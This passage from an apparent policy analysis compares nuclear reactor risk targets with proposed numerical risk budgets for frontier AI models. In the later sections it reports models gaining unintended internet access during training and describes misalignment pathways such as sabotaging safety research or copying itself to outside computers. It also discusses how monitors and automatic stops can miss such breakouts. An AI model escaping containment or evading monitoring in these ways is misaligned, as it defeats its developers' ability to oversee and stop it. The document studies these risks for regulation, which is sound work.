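But one tsunami caused all three accidents. If core damage always struck three reactors at once, the same target would allow one such event in 30,000 reactor-years. The chance of at least one in 1,500 reactor-years would then be about 1 in 20, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. The accidents were also linked after the wave struck. Siu and colleagues describe how workers connected a mobile power supply to a system at Unit 2 the following afternoon, and the hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged it minutes later.

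The reply makes the record weaker evidence against the target, but it does not make the much lower estimates plausible. If every Japanese reactor had a true CDF of one in a million, close to the lowest estimates for the 11 reactors today, the chance of a triple accident in 1,500 reactor-years would be only about 1 in 2,000. Defenders of the older estimates can correctly say that these were never presented as covering tsunamis. The estimates therefore described only part of the risk, and Fukushima suggests it was the smaller part.

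Choosing Japan because an accident happened there also risks hindsight bias. The world's power reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years by the time of the accident. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi, as one event each, gives about one severe accident per 5,000 reactor-years. That rate is twice the Japanese target for core damage, but an estimate from three events has a wide margin of error, and the Chernobyl reactor had a very different design.

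Japanese operators now estimate the risk from earthquakes and tsunamis. According to Zheng and colleagues, the operators' figures for individual external hazards lie between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10 billion per reactor-year, below those for internal faults. Some of the improvement is real, because operators have strengthened their plants since 2011. But at 1 in 10 billion, the possibility that the analysis is flawed can add far more risk than the analysis itself calculates. If a tsunami study has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and the true frequency in that case is 1 in 10,000, the combined figure is about 1 in 10 million, a thousand times the calculated one.

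### How far experts disagree about AI

Frontier AI has no equivalent of 1,500 reactor-years, so estimates of catastrophic risk rest mostly on judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers also lacked large statistical trials. The paper argues that decision-makers often have to use imprecise and contested expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice with consequences.

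The estimates differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 12 per cent among the experts and about 2 per cent among the superforecasters. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

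Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the tournament's two group estimates for the death of a tenth of humanity are about 1,500 and 270 in a million per year. The estimates differ by almost a factor of six, but both exceed the invented ceiling of 100 in a million, which also covers much smaller disasters. A possible flaw matters less in estimates this high than in a claim of safety, though the experts could still be wrong by a large factor.

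Breaking the risk into steps makes disagreements more specific, but the uncertainty remains large. The top of Righetti's 90 per cent range for engineered epidemics with AI help is almost 90 times the bottom. If the imaginary model's biological misuse estimate had an error factor of 10, the median would have to be below 0.94 in a million for the mean to stay within biological misuse's share of the budget, 2.5 in a million.

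Nobody can yet check forecasts of catastrophe, but forecasts of AI progress have a poor record. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave an 8.6 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median superforecaster gave 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts in the institute's biosecurity study also underestimated the pace of progress. These errors suggest that people can underestimate how soon a danger will arrive. They are weaker evidence of how likely an attack is once AI has the ability, since that also depends on attackers and defences.

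How an analyst combines experts' estimates can matter as much as which experts they ask. If three experts put a model's risk at 1, 10 and 1,000 in a million, the median is 10 and the mean is 337. The median ignores how high the third estimate is, while the mean depends almost entirely on it. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors compare their reasons and revise their estimates, then choose the highest reasonable figure to avoid underestimating the risk. That is sensible for deciding which dangers need attention. But for a budget based on the mean, the assessors would also need to record how plausible they found each estimate. Otherwise, the total would depend on how cautious they happened to be.

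### What a budget statement should record

A developer that reports only "2.7 in a million" leaves a regulator unable to tell whether the figure is comparable with the budget. This is an invented statement for the imaginary model:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Mean | 2.7 in a million per model-year, against a budget of 5. The figure rises to 2.8 with an allowance for flawed analysis, based on two independent assessments. |
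| Range | 0.1 to 10 in a million, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The range covers test data and expert estimates, but no alternative models of an attack. |
| Scope | The hosted version, with its current tools and safeguards. Biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control, each with its own estimate. |
| Exclusions | Theft of the weights, and attacks that combine this model with another company's. |
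| Expiry | After three months, or earlier if the model, its tools, its safeguards or its group of users changes. |

The excluded risks need estimates too. The model appears to be 2.2 in a million under its budget, but the risk from theft alone might exceed that margin. If the developer cannot estimate an excluded risk, the regulator could set aside part of the budget for it or refuse to compare the total with the limit. Otherwise, a developer could lower its estimate by leaving out whatever it understood least, as the Shimane review did with tsunamis.

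Separate estimates for each kind of harm would help a regulator find the weakest part of the case. Wisakanto and colleagues also want assessors to record the evidence and assumptions behind each step, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. Some of this would have to stay confidential. Japanese operators publish most results of their risk assessments but withhold information on which equipment matters most, for security reasons. An AI developer could likewise give the regulator a list of its most important safeguards but not publish it, since the list could help attackers.

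Japanese operators normally repeat their probabilistic assessments every five years. That interval would be far too long for a model whose developer updates it every month, and even an unchanged model can become riskier as attackers learn. If risk estimates expired, the developer would have to show that an old estimate still holds, and the regulator would not have to prove that it had become wrong.

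## Deciding what happens when an estimate meets or misses its budget

The imaginary model has an estimated risk of 2.8 in a million per year, against a budget of 5 in a million. Its developer might take that as permission to release the model. Nuclear regulators have much better estimates to work with, and most of them still don't let such a number settle a decision by itself. They use numbers in four ways:

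- As a binding limit. An operator that exceeds it breaks the law.
- As a goal for the rules as a whole. Regulators ask whether plants that follow the rules are safe enough, and change the rules if they aren't.
- As a screen. Regulators use the number to choose which proposed safety improvements deserve a full study.
- As a reference value. Analysts compare their results with it, but a miss has no automatic consequence.

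### Binding limits

Britain's safety principles for nuclear sites contain many numerical levels, but only two were legal limits in the edition that the Japan Atomic Energy Agency reviewed. Both limit radiation doses in normal operation, to 20 millisieverts a year for a radiation worker and 1 millisievert a year for a member of the public. All the levels for accidents are targets. An employer can measure a worker's dose with a badge, but nobody can measure the frequency of an accident that has never happened.

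The United States made a similar division in Part 53, its optional new rules for advanced reactors, which were published in the Federal Register on 30 March 2026 (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*). The rules set a dose limit of 25 rem (250 millisieverts) for the standard accidents that a design has to withstand (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). For other accidents, applicants propose their own measures of total risk and their own targets (Mondaq, *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*).

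The NRC's commissioners had earlier refused to write the agency's two health objectives into these rules. Besides the worry about limiting new designs, Zheng and colleagues report that industry groups argued the dose limits already protected the public well enough.

A regulator can set a binding limit on calculated risk, as the United States does for casualties from space launches. But the FAA settled on the present figure only after the Air Force had made thousands of launches. In 1990 the NRC's commissioners decided that risk estimates for reactors were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, according to the NRC history.

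That objection applies even more strongly to AI. But American reactors already had to meet detailed rules on design, testing and operation, so the commissioners could leave risk estimates out of licensing standards and still have plenty to enforce. AI developers face far fewer such rules. If their risk budgets had no legal force either, a regulator might have no way to stop a dangerous release.

### Goals for the rules as a whole

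American regulators presume that a plant that complies with their rules adequately protects the public. In 1987 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed using the safety goals to test that presumption. NRC staff would estimate the risk from a sample of plants and use the results to judge the rules, not to pass or fail individual plants. The commissioners supported the committee's recommendations. An error in one plant's estimate matters less under this approach because the staff can compare many plants.

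Japan's 2003 draft treated a missed goal first as a sign of weak rules, not as proof that the plant was unsafe. This makes sense when a plant has followed every rule and still looks too risky, since other plants may have the same problem. But a plant with a real defect could keep running while regulators revised the rules.

In 2018, two advisory panels told Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority not to compare its goals and rules by probability alone. According to Narumiya, the panels also said that the goals expressed a resolve never to repeat an accident like Fukushima and to keep improving safety, and that the Authority should refer to them when it writes rules.

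The panels had good reason to distrust a direct comparison, because the older estimates had covered tsunamis poorly. They also allowed probabilities to be used alongside other evidence. But if the Authority never makes the comparison, nobody can find out whether its rules fall short of its goals.

An AI regulator could compare the total risk from all developers with the invented ceiling of 100 in a million per year. If every developer followed the rules and the total was still 300 in a million, the rules would be too weak. A model can be released and retired in less time than it takes to rewrite a regulation, so the regulator would also need a way to decide about individual models.

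### The American backfit rule

The backfit rule governs when the NRC may order changes to a plant it has already licensed. After a 1987 court ruling, the NRC divided such orders into two tiers, as Zheng and colleagues explain. In one tier, the NRC may not consider the cost of a change that is necessary for adequate protection or to make a plant comply with its existing obligations. After Fukushima, the agency used this tier to order plants to prepare for natural disasters more extreme than their designs allowed for.

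The NRC has to show that any other improvement would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost. The agency ordered stronger containment vents on this basis.

The safety goals serve as a screen for the second tier. Under the NRC's guidelines, a change that lowers core damage frequency (CDF) by at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly counts as a substantial improvement, and the staff can then weigh its costs. The staff also pay more attention if the containment would fail early in more than one in ten core-damage accidents.

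A screen protects operators from many minor demands, some of which can do harm. In the early 1980s, before the NRC centralised control of such demands, plants had to start their emergency diesel generators from cold so often that the engines wore out early.

Improvements at the riskiest plants are the most likely to pass the screen. A reactor with a CDF of 1 in 100,000 could not cut it by 1 in 10,000, so an improvement there would need some other justification. An AI regulator could use a similar screen to decide which new safeguards to require for models already in service, but it would not help the regulator decide whether to release a model in the first place.

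### Britain's two levels and the duty below them

Britain sets an upper and a lower level for both individual risk and large accidents. For a person outside a site, the upper level for the risk of death from accidents there is 1 in 10,000 per year and the lower is 1 in a million, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. Japan's safety goal has the same value as the British lower level.

Zheng and colleagues write that a plant above the upper level must stop operating, but the Japanese review found that inspectors do not necessarily treat that level as a limit for existing plants, which may have been built to older standards. A new plant should at least meet the upper level. Releasing an AI model is more like opening a new plant, because people do not yet depend on it and a delay is usually less disruptive than a shutdown.

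The duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) applies above, between and below the two levels. It comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* makes the operator responsible for managing risk. An operator that rejects a safety improvement must show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The higher the risk, the greater the disproportion must be. Fuketa explains that, under British guidance, an operator generally should not use the lower level as a design target or as proof that it has done enough.

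An invented example shows how the duty might apply to AI. Suppose extra monitoring would cut a model's risk of catastrophe by 1 in a million per year and cost $2 million a year. If society values each death averted at $10 million and the average catastrophe kills 10,000 people, the benefit is:

0.000001 × 10,000 × $10 million = $100,000 per year

The monitoring costs 20 times as much as the harm it prevents, so the developer could probably refuse it. If the average catastrophe kills a million people, the benefit rises to $10 million a year and the developer should pay for the monitoring. The invented ceiling counts each event as one catastrophe regardless of the death toll, so a developer would also need an estimate of severity to apply ALARP.

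The duty has critics in Japan and Britain. A Japanese study group that Fuketa cites said that spending without careful thought on plants already below the lower level was clearly excessive, and called the result a "comical" picture of safety. Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found that the current interpretation of "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion and adds cost and delay. The taskforce wants the government to define how much nuclear risk is tolerable, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*. The UK government has promised to apply safety standards proportionately, "including in relation to cost", and ONR began a consultation on new safety principles in July 2026.

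American regulators are moving further away from such a duty for radiation doses. ANS's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) from its rules while keeping the dose limits. The NRC argues that ALARA can lead to overly cautious measures at low doses, and wants a "less-subjective, graded approach".

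These criticisms are strongest where the remaining risk is small and well understood. An AI developer whose risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten has a better reason to add cheap safeguards, even when the estimate is within budget.

### Why France avoids targets

According to Narumiya, French regulators object to probabilistic targets because it is very hard to prove that a plant meets one, and because an operator that has met its target may stop improving even when further improvements would be cheap. France therefore uses such figures as "orientation values". The regulator's technical guide gives a CDF below 1 in 100,000 per year for new reactors. Operators of existing reactors must carry out risk assessments and may compare the results with a reference value, but this value is not a regulatory limit.

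France uses reviews every ten years to keep raising safety standards. In each review, the operator has to check that its plant meets current requirements and then compare it with the most modern designs. Zheng and colleagues report that the latest reviews of France's 900-megawatt reactors led to major additions, including equipment to stabilise a molten core inside the containment. The regulator can make such improvements a condition of further operation.

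The French method works without a precise risk estimate, which is an advantage for AI, but it needs a better design to compare with. If the safest available AI model still posed a risk far above its budget, bringing every other model up to its standard would not be enough.

### Targets that are too easy or too hard

The reported core-damage frequencies of Japan's reactors are already far below the usual target of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Zheng and colleagues fear that adopting this target could revive the "safety myth", the pre-Fukushima belief that a plant was completely safe if it complied with the rules.

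A much stricter target has the opposite problem, because operators may tailor their estimates to meet it. Zheng and colleagues call this the "curse of 10⁻⁶" and warn that it would make the assessment less useful for finding the plant's weaknesses. Japanese regulators do not verify operators' assessments in depth, so they are poorly placed to detect this tailoring, and few people in Japan specialise in such assessments.

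Frontier AI is closer to the second problem. Righetti's figures for biological attacks imply about 700 in a million per year for each of the 12 imaginary models if nobody adds safeguards. A developer with a budget of 5 in a million could lower the estimate with better safeguards, but it could do so more easily by assuming that fewer attackers exist or that more of them fail. A regulator should be suspicious if many models' estimates fall just below the limit.

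Japan's expert committee on safety goals also worried that a target would end efforts to improve. When it asked members whether Japan should publish both an upper and a lower level, nine of the 15 who answered wanted both, two wanted only the upper, two wanted only the lower, and two were neutral. Narukawa's summary records the concern that people would think the duty to improve stops at the lower level. The committee's working group proposed a single level for operators to aim for. An operator that met it would still have to improve safety, and the regulator would still take an interest in the plant.

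### Targets below each plant's own estimate

Zheng and colleagues propose a system with two layers. In the first, the regulator would set national limits on the individual risk of death and the frequency of large caesium releases, and every plant would have to meet them. They give Japan's interim figures as examples.

In the second layer, each operator sets targets for its own plant, which must be below the plant's current estimates. For example, an operator that reports a CDF of 5 in 100,000 might propose a target of 1 in 100,000. Every ten years it would update the estimate, set new targets and commit to physical or operational improvements. The regulator would review the plans and the risk models behind them.

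The proposal deals well with targets that are too easy, because even a very safe plant has something to improve. It also gives the operator a reason to look for its own plant's weaknesses. But it rewards an operator for reporting a high starting figure. Take two identical reactors, each with a true CDF of 1 in 100,000:

| | Reported CDF | Target | Real reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest operator | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 | Fivefold |
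| Operator that overstates | 5 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | None |

The second operator can reach its target by replacing its pessimistic assumptions with realistic ones. Zheng and colleagues recognise that their system might encourage optimistic modelling, so they require real improvements. The second operator could then no longer meet its target without making any, but it could make one minor improvement and get the rest of the reduction from the new assumptions. To catch this, the regulator would have to check the original estimate in depth.

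A better test would use the same risk model to compare the plant before and after the improvement. The second operator would then have to cut its overstated figure fivefold through changes to the plant, as the honest operator does. An operator could still manipulate the result by exaggerating the danger from one old pump, replacing it cheaply and claiming a large reduction.

Operators might also save some improvements for later, because one that cuts its risk more than it promised starts the next review with a lower estimate and has to accept a stricter target. The NRC avoided this problem in 1990, when reactor designers voluntarily aimed for a CDF below 1 in 100,000. The commissioners praised the aim but said they would not make it a requirement.

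For AI, the two layers would give developers opposing incentives. The first would reward an estimate low enough to meet the budget, while the second would reward a higher estimate with an easier target for improvement, so the most convenient figure would be just under 5 in a million. ALARP avoids the second incentive because it compares each safeguard's benefit with its cost. An AI regulator could keep the first layer and replace the second with a list of possible safeguards. The developer would have to adopt each one or explain why its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

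### A decision procedure for an AI release

One possible rule is that an estimate clearly above the budget would stop a release, but an estimate below it would not be enough to approve one. Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed analyses supports this rule, because an undiscovered flaw matters far more in a low risk estimate than in a high one.

To apply the limit, the regulator would calculate the mean risk under each set of assumptions that competent analysts could defend. Each calculation would include an allowance for excluded risks such as theft. These invented results are in millionths per year, for models with a budget of 5:

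| Model | Lowest mean | Highest mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 4.4 | Clearly within budget |
| B | 40 | 300 | Clearly outside budget |
| C | 2 | 60 | Too uncertain to tell |

The third result is for cases where analysts cannot agree how likely each set of assumptions is. If they could agree, model C would not need it. For example, with a 90 per cent chance that the lower figure is right and a 10 per cent chance that the higher one is, model C's mean would be 7.8 in a million and it would fail.

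The regulator and developer would then proceed as follows:

| | Clearly within | Clearly outside | Too uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer, once the regulator accepts the estimate | The regulator, which refuses release | The regulator, which may allow a limited trial |
| Evidence needed | Two independent assessments, and proof that no single failure could cause a catastrophe | For a new application, tests of the changed model or safeguards | A worst-case estimate for the trial, and a list of results that would settle the question |
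| Ways to reduce the risk | Any safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate | Fewer tools, narrower access, stronger safeguards or further training | A small group of vetted users, close monitoring and a fixed end date |
| When to reopen the decision | After three months, a relevant change or a serious incident | When the developer has made a real change or has important new evidence | At the end of the trial, or at once after a serious incident |

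If model A's estimate is **clearly within budget** and the regulator has checked it, the developer can decide whether to release the model, since it knows the commercial case best. One confirmed incident may be enough to reopen the decision. In the earlier example, the safeguards could fail once in 400 years. If they were that reliable, the chance of a failure in the first year would be only about 1 in 400, so an early failure would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low.

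**Clearly outside budget.** The developer of model B should not be able to overrule a refusal, because most of the people at risk are outside the company. It could apply again with better safeguards, tested by the same method. It could also challenge the original assumptions, but independent analysts would have to review the new ones, because otherwise the easiest way to pass would be to keep revising the analysis.

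An elected government might still want to allow the release, for example if the model were needed to stop an attack already under way. It should make the exception publicly and for a limited time. Japan's decision to tolerate the risk of a giant eruption is a precedent for putting a social judgement ahead of a number, although the regulator made that judgement rather than an elected government.

If the estimate for a hosted model in service rises above the budget, the developer can restrict the model within hours. It should start with the riskiest tools and users, and withdraw the model if that is not enough. Hospitals or other essential services that depend on the model might need a short transition. A model with open weights cannot be withdrawn, so the regulator could only deduct the excess from the developer's future budget and pay for outside defences. The regulator should therefore approve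 an open release only if the model is clearly within budget for every year that people might use it.

If several models fail for the same reason, the regulator should also follow Japan's 2003 draft and look for a weakness in its own rules. The refusals should remain in force while it does so.

**Too uncertain to tell.** A trial of model C has to be safe enough even if the worst estimate is right. Suppose that a trial lasts three months and that limiting access to vetted users cuts the yearly rate of risk to a tenth:

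60 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 1.5 in a million

That fits within the budget. Four such trials in a row would use 6 in a million and exceed it, so the developer could not keep the model in service indefinitely by renewing the trial.

The calculation works only if having fewer users reduces the risk. That is plausible for misuse, but a model that might escape human control could be as dangerous with 100 users as with a million. If loss of control accounts for most of the uncertainty, the developer should test the model in isolation first.

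Since catastrophes are too rare to count, the trial has to measure intermediate events, such as safeguard failures and attempts to act outside the authorised environment. The developer and regulator should agree beforehand which results would count for or against release. If the trial is inconclusive, the developer should not release the model until there is better evidence, because developers could otherwise gain by keeping their estimates vague.

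## Whether frontier AI developers could adopt such budgets now

The release procedure for models A, B and C needs a permitted level of risk and a risk estimate to compare with it. At the end of 2026, the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI contain a number for neither.

### What the current frameworks promise

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers, among other cases, models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It recommends that the developer of such a model make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, either through its products or with stolen weights. The policy does not quantify "significantly". The numbers it does use, such as a threshold for a doubling of the pace of AI progress, describe what models can do.

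An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to bring the absolute risk from its own models down to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic has dropped that commitment, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It now separates the measures it will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot carry out alone. This moves away from a risk budget, which limits each developer whatever the others do. But a ceiling that applied to every developer would answer Anthropic's objection.

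OpenAI's written policy comes closer to a budget, though it sets no maximum probability. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then uses its capability tiers and a safety margin to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning, much like the expiry conditions in a budget statement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework was under way.

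In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework relied on levels of dangerous capability, and Meta's on catastrophic outcomes that its models must not uniquely enable. xAI's framework of August 2025 set a numerical target, requiring a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. In reactor terms, this is a performance goal without a safety goal to derive it from. It is also 2,000 times looser than the hypothetical target of 2.5 safeguard failures in 100,000 attempts. The real gap is wider, because an attacker can make many requests in one attempt.

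*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would score 54 per cent.

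| Part of risk management | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another, but copying would help much less with risk analysis, which a budget depends on most. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing frontier AI risks are still being developed. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

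The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and three people worked on both the framework and the assessment. The framework requires an explicit limit on probability and severity, so the low scores show that companies do not set one, but not that they should. The scores also measure what companies promise in their documents, which may differ from what they do. These documents change quickly, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

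### Anthropic's 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses risks from misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here means that a model pursues something its developer would object to. The report describes eight ways this could lead to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research and a model copying itself to outside computers.

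The misalignment section is built much like a reactor risk assessment. It separates known misalignment from severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, and divides the unnoticed kind according to whether it would appear in many situations or only a few. As the blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, each part of the risk then has three factors:

risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

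Anthropic gives the factors in words. It considers unnoticed misalignment across many situations "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An analyst cannot multiply those phrases without choosing numbers for them. Suppose that the first means 1 in 100 and that the second leaves 40 per cent of the harm unprevented. The imaginary developer has 5 in a million a year for training and internal use. To stay within that, the probability of a catastrophe from such misalignment, if no safeguard worked, would have to be:

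0.000005 ÷ (0.01 × 0.4) = 0.00125, or 1 in 800

If "very unlikely" means 1 in 10,000 instead, that probability could be as high as 1 in 8, so the same verbal rating could pass or fail depending on the number it stands for.

Anthropic's claims implied that the overall misalignment risk was very low, but the company raised the rating to "low" to allow for uncertainty. This is a sensible upward adjustment, similar to using a mean that is higher than the median, but we can't tell how large it is without knowing how far apart "very low" and "low" are.

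The report covers a model that Anthropic used only internally and considered somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A budget for training and internal use would require this kind of coverage. But cyberattacks are not among the report's main threats, so it has no estimate to compare with a share of the budget set aside for them, like the one in the invented allocation.

Much of the argument depends on Anthropic noticing if its models misbehaved. thezvi doubts that it would, because the company discovered its models' unintended internet access only when it searched its records after OpenAI's incident. That late discovery makes a very small figure for the third factor hard to defend, although missing a fault in a test environment is different from missing deliberate sabotage.

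### What outside reviewers concluded

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low more than it supports the reasoning behind it. The reviewers agreed with the conclusion as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

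The argument that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe does not carry over to a more capable model. A risk budget based on this argument would need a new estimate for each more capable model, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

Reviews of Anthropic's work on automated research followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) accepted that the risk described in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

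Reviewers can agree that a risk is "low" while disagreeing about much of the evidence, and one might mean 1 in 1,000 while another means 1 in a million. They would find it harder to agree on a number, but asking for one would reveal their disagreement, which would be useful to a regulator.

Timing is another problem. The August report described the situation on 15 July. METR published its misalignment review 97 days after that date and its November review 113 days after it. Estimates in the invented budget statement expire after three months, so one made on 15 July would have lapsed before either review appeared.

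The reviewers' access varied as well. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers have to trust METR on those conclusions, which is better than having to trust the developer, but a regulator would need to be able to redo the calculations.

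### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

Unlike Anthropic's report, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives fixed points at which a budget could apply. OpenAI requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. At each review, a developer could compare the model's estimated risk with the share of the budget set for that review.

The company also describes a safeguard whose performance an engineer could measure. The company trains frontier models without live internet access, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, 日本時事新聞 reports. A central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

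Speed is only part of what a risk estimate needs. Suppose that monitoring detects 90 per cent of breakouts and that the stop system works 99 per cent of the time:

0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891

Suppose, using invented rates, that monitoring detects 90 per cent of breakouts and the stop system halts 99 per cent of those detected. About 11 breakouts in 100 would continue. A perfect stop system would reduce that only to 10, while raising detection to 99 per cent would reduce it to two. This example shows why a developer should measure missed detections before trying to stop breakouts a few seconds sooner.

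From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The company treated an intermediate event as a reason to stop, without first calculating the probability of a catastrophe. A budget could keep the rule of stopping after such events and add a limit on how often they may occur.

OpenAI aims to write safety cases, which would supply the argument linking these safeguards to the risk. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

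According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring increases the computing required by about 20 per cent. An analyst applying ALARP could use that figure to estimate the monitoring's cost, but would still need to know how much risk it removes.

OpenAI makes the final judgement on safeguards itself. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside scrutiny is starting to grow. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't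 be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

| Part of a risk budget | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level limit | Risk that the benefits justify | "Acceptable" remaining risk |
| Division among kinds of harm | Separate assessments of three threats | Separate tiers for four risks |
| Intermediate events | Eight pathways, rated in words | Loss of containment, with an automatic stop |
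| Estimate | Three factors, rated in words | Severity and probability, judged against tiers |
| Decision | Company judgement | Company review before each stage |
| Outside check | Reviews after the fact | Embedded assessors, in a pilot |

Anthropic's report assesses the covered models together, as a developer-wide budget would require. But it rates the risk as "low", and a regulator could not add that rating to another company's "acceptable" and compare the total with a ceiling.

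### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm, either quantitatively or qualitatively, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, leave a safety margin, and not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. The tiers they use to judge risk must refer to capabilities and may also include risk estimates. A developer could therefore use a numerical budget alongside capability tiers, but the code does not require one.

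California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, so it may include a numerical limit. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation.

The law may nevertheless discourage a company from doing so. A prosecutor could much more easily prove that a company broke a promise to keep risk below 5 in a million than a promise to keep it "acceptable". A company could at first publish its estimates outside its framework, though SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The prohibition exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest estimate that proved wrong would have some protection.

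New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A numerical budget could have given that phrase a definite meaning. But the governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. All three regimes would permit a numerical budget without requiring one.

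### The argument over adopting a number

One reason to adopt a numerical risk budget is that it would help outsiders compare developers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first for risk assessment, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Those grades concern how companies manage risk, but a well-run company with a very capable model could still pose more risk than a careless company with a weak one. Only an estimate of the risk itself would show this.

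A numerical budget would also make explicit the level of risk that developers already accept through their choice of safeguards. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit limit makes any later weakening visible. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. thezvi expects developers to change a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it. A company could still double its limit from 5 to 10 in a million, but everyone would see the change.

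The third benefit is that a budget gives developers a reason to collect data on how often safeguards fail, since nobody can fill in a budget statement without it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, makes the related argument that companies' claims about loss of control are still too imprecise to verify, and that companies and outside investigators should produce far more concrete evidence.

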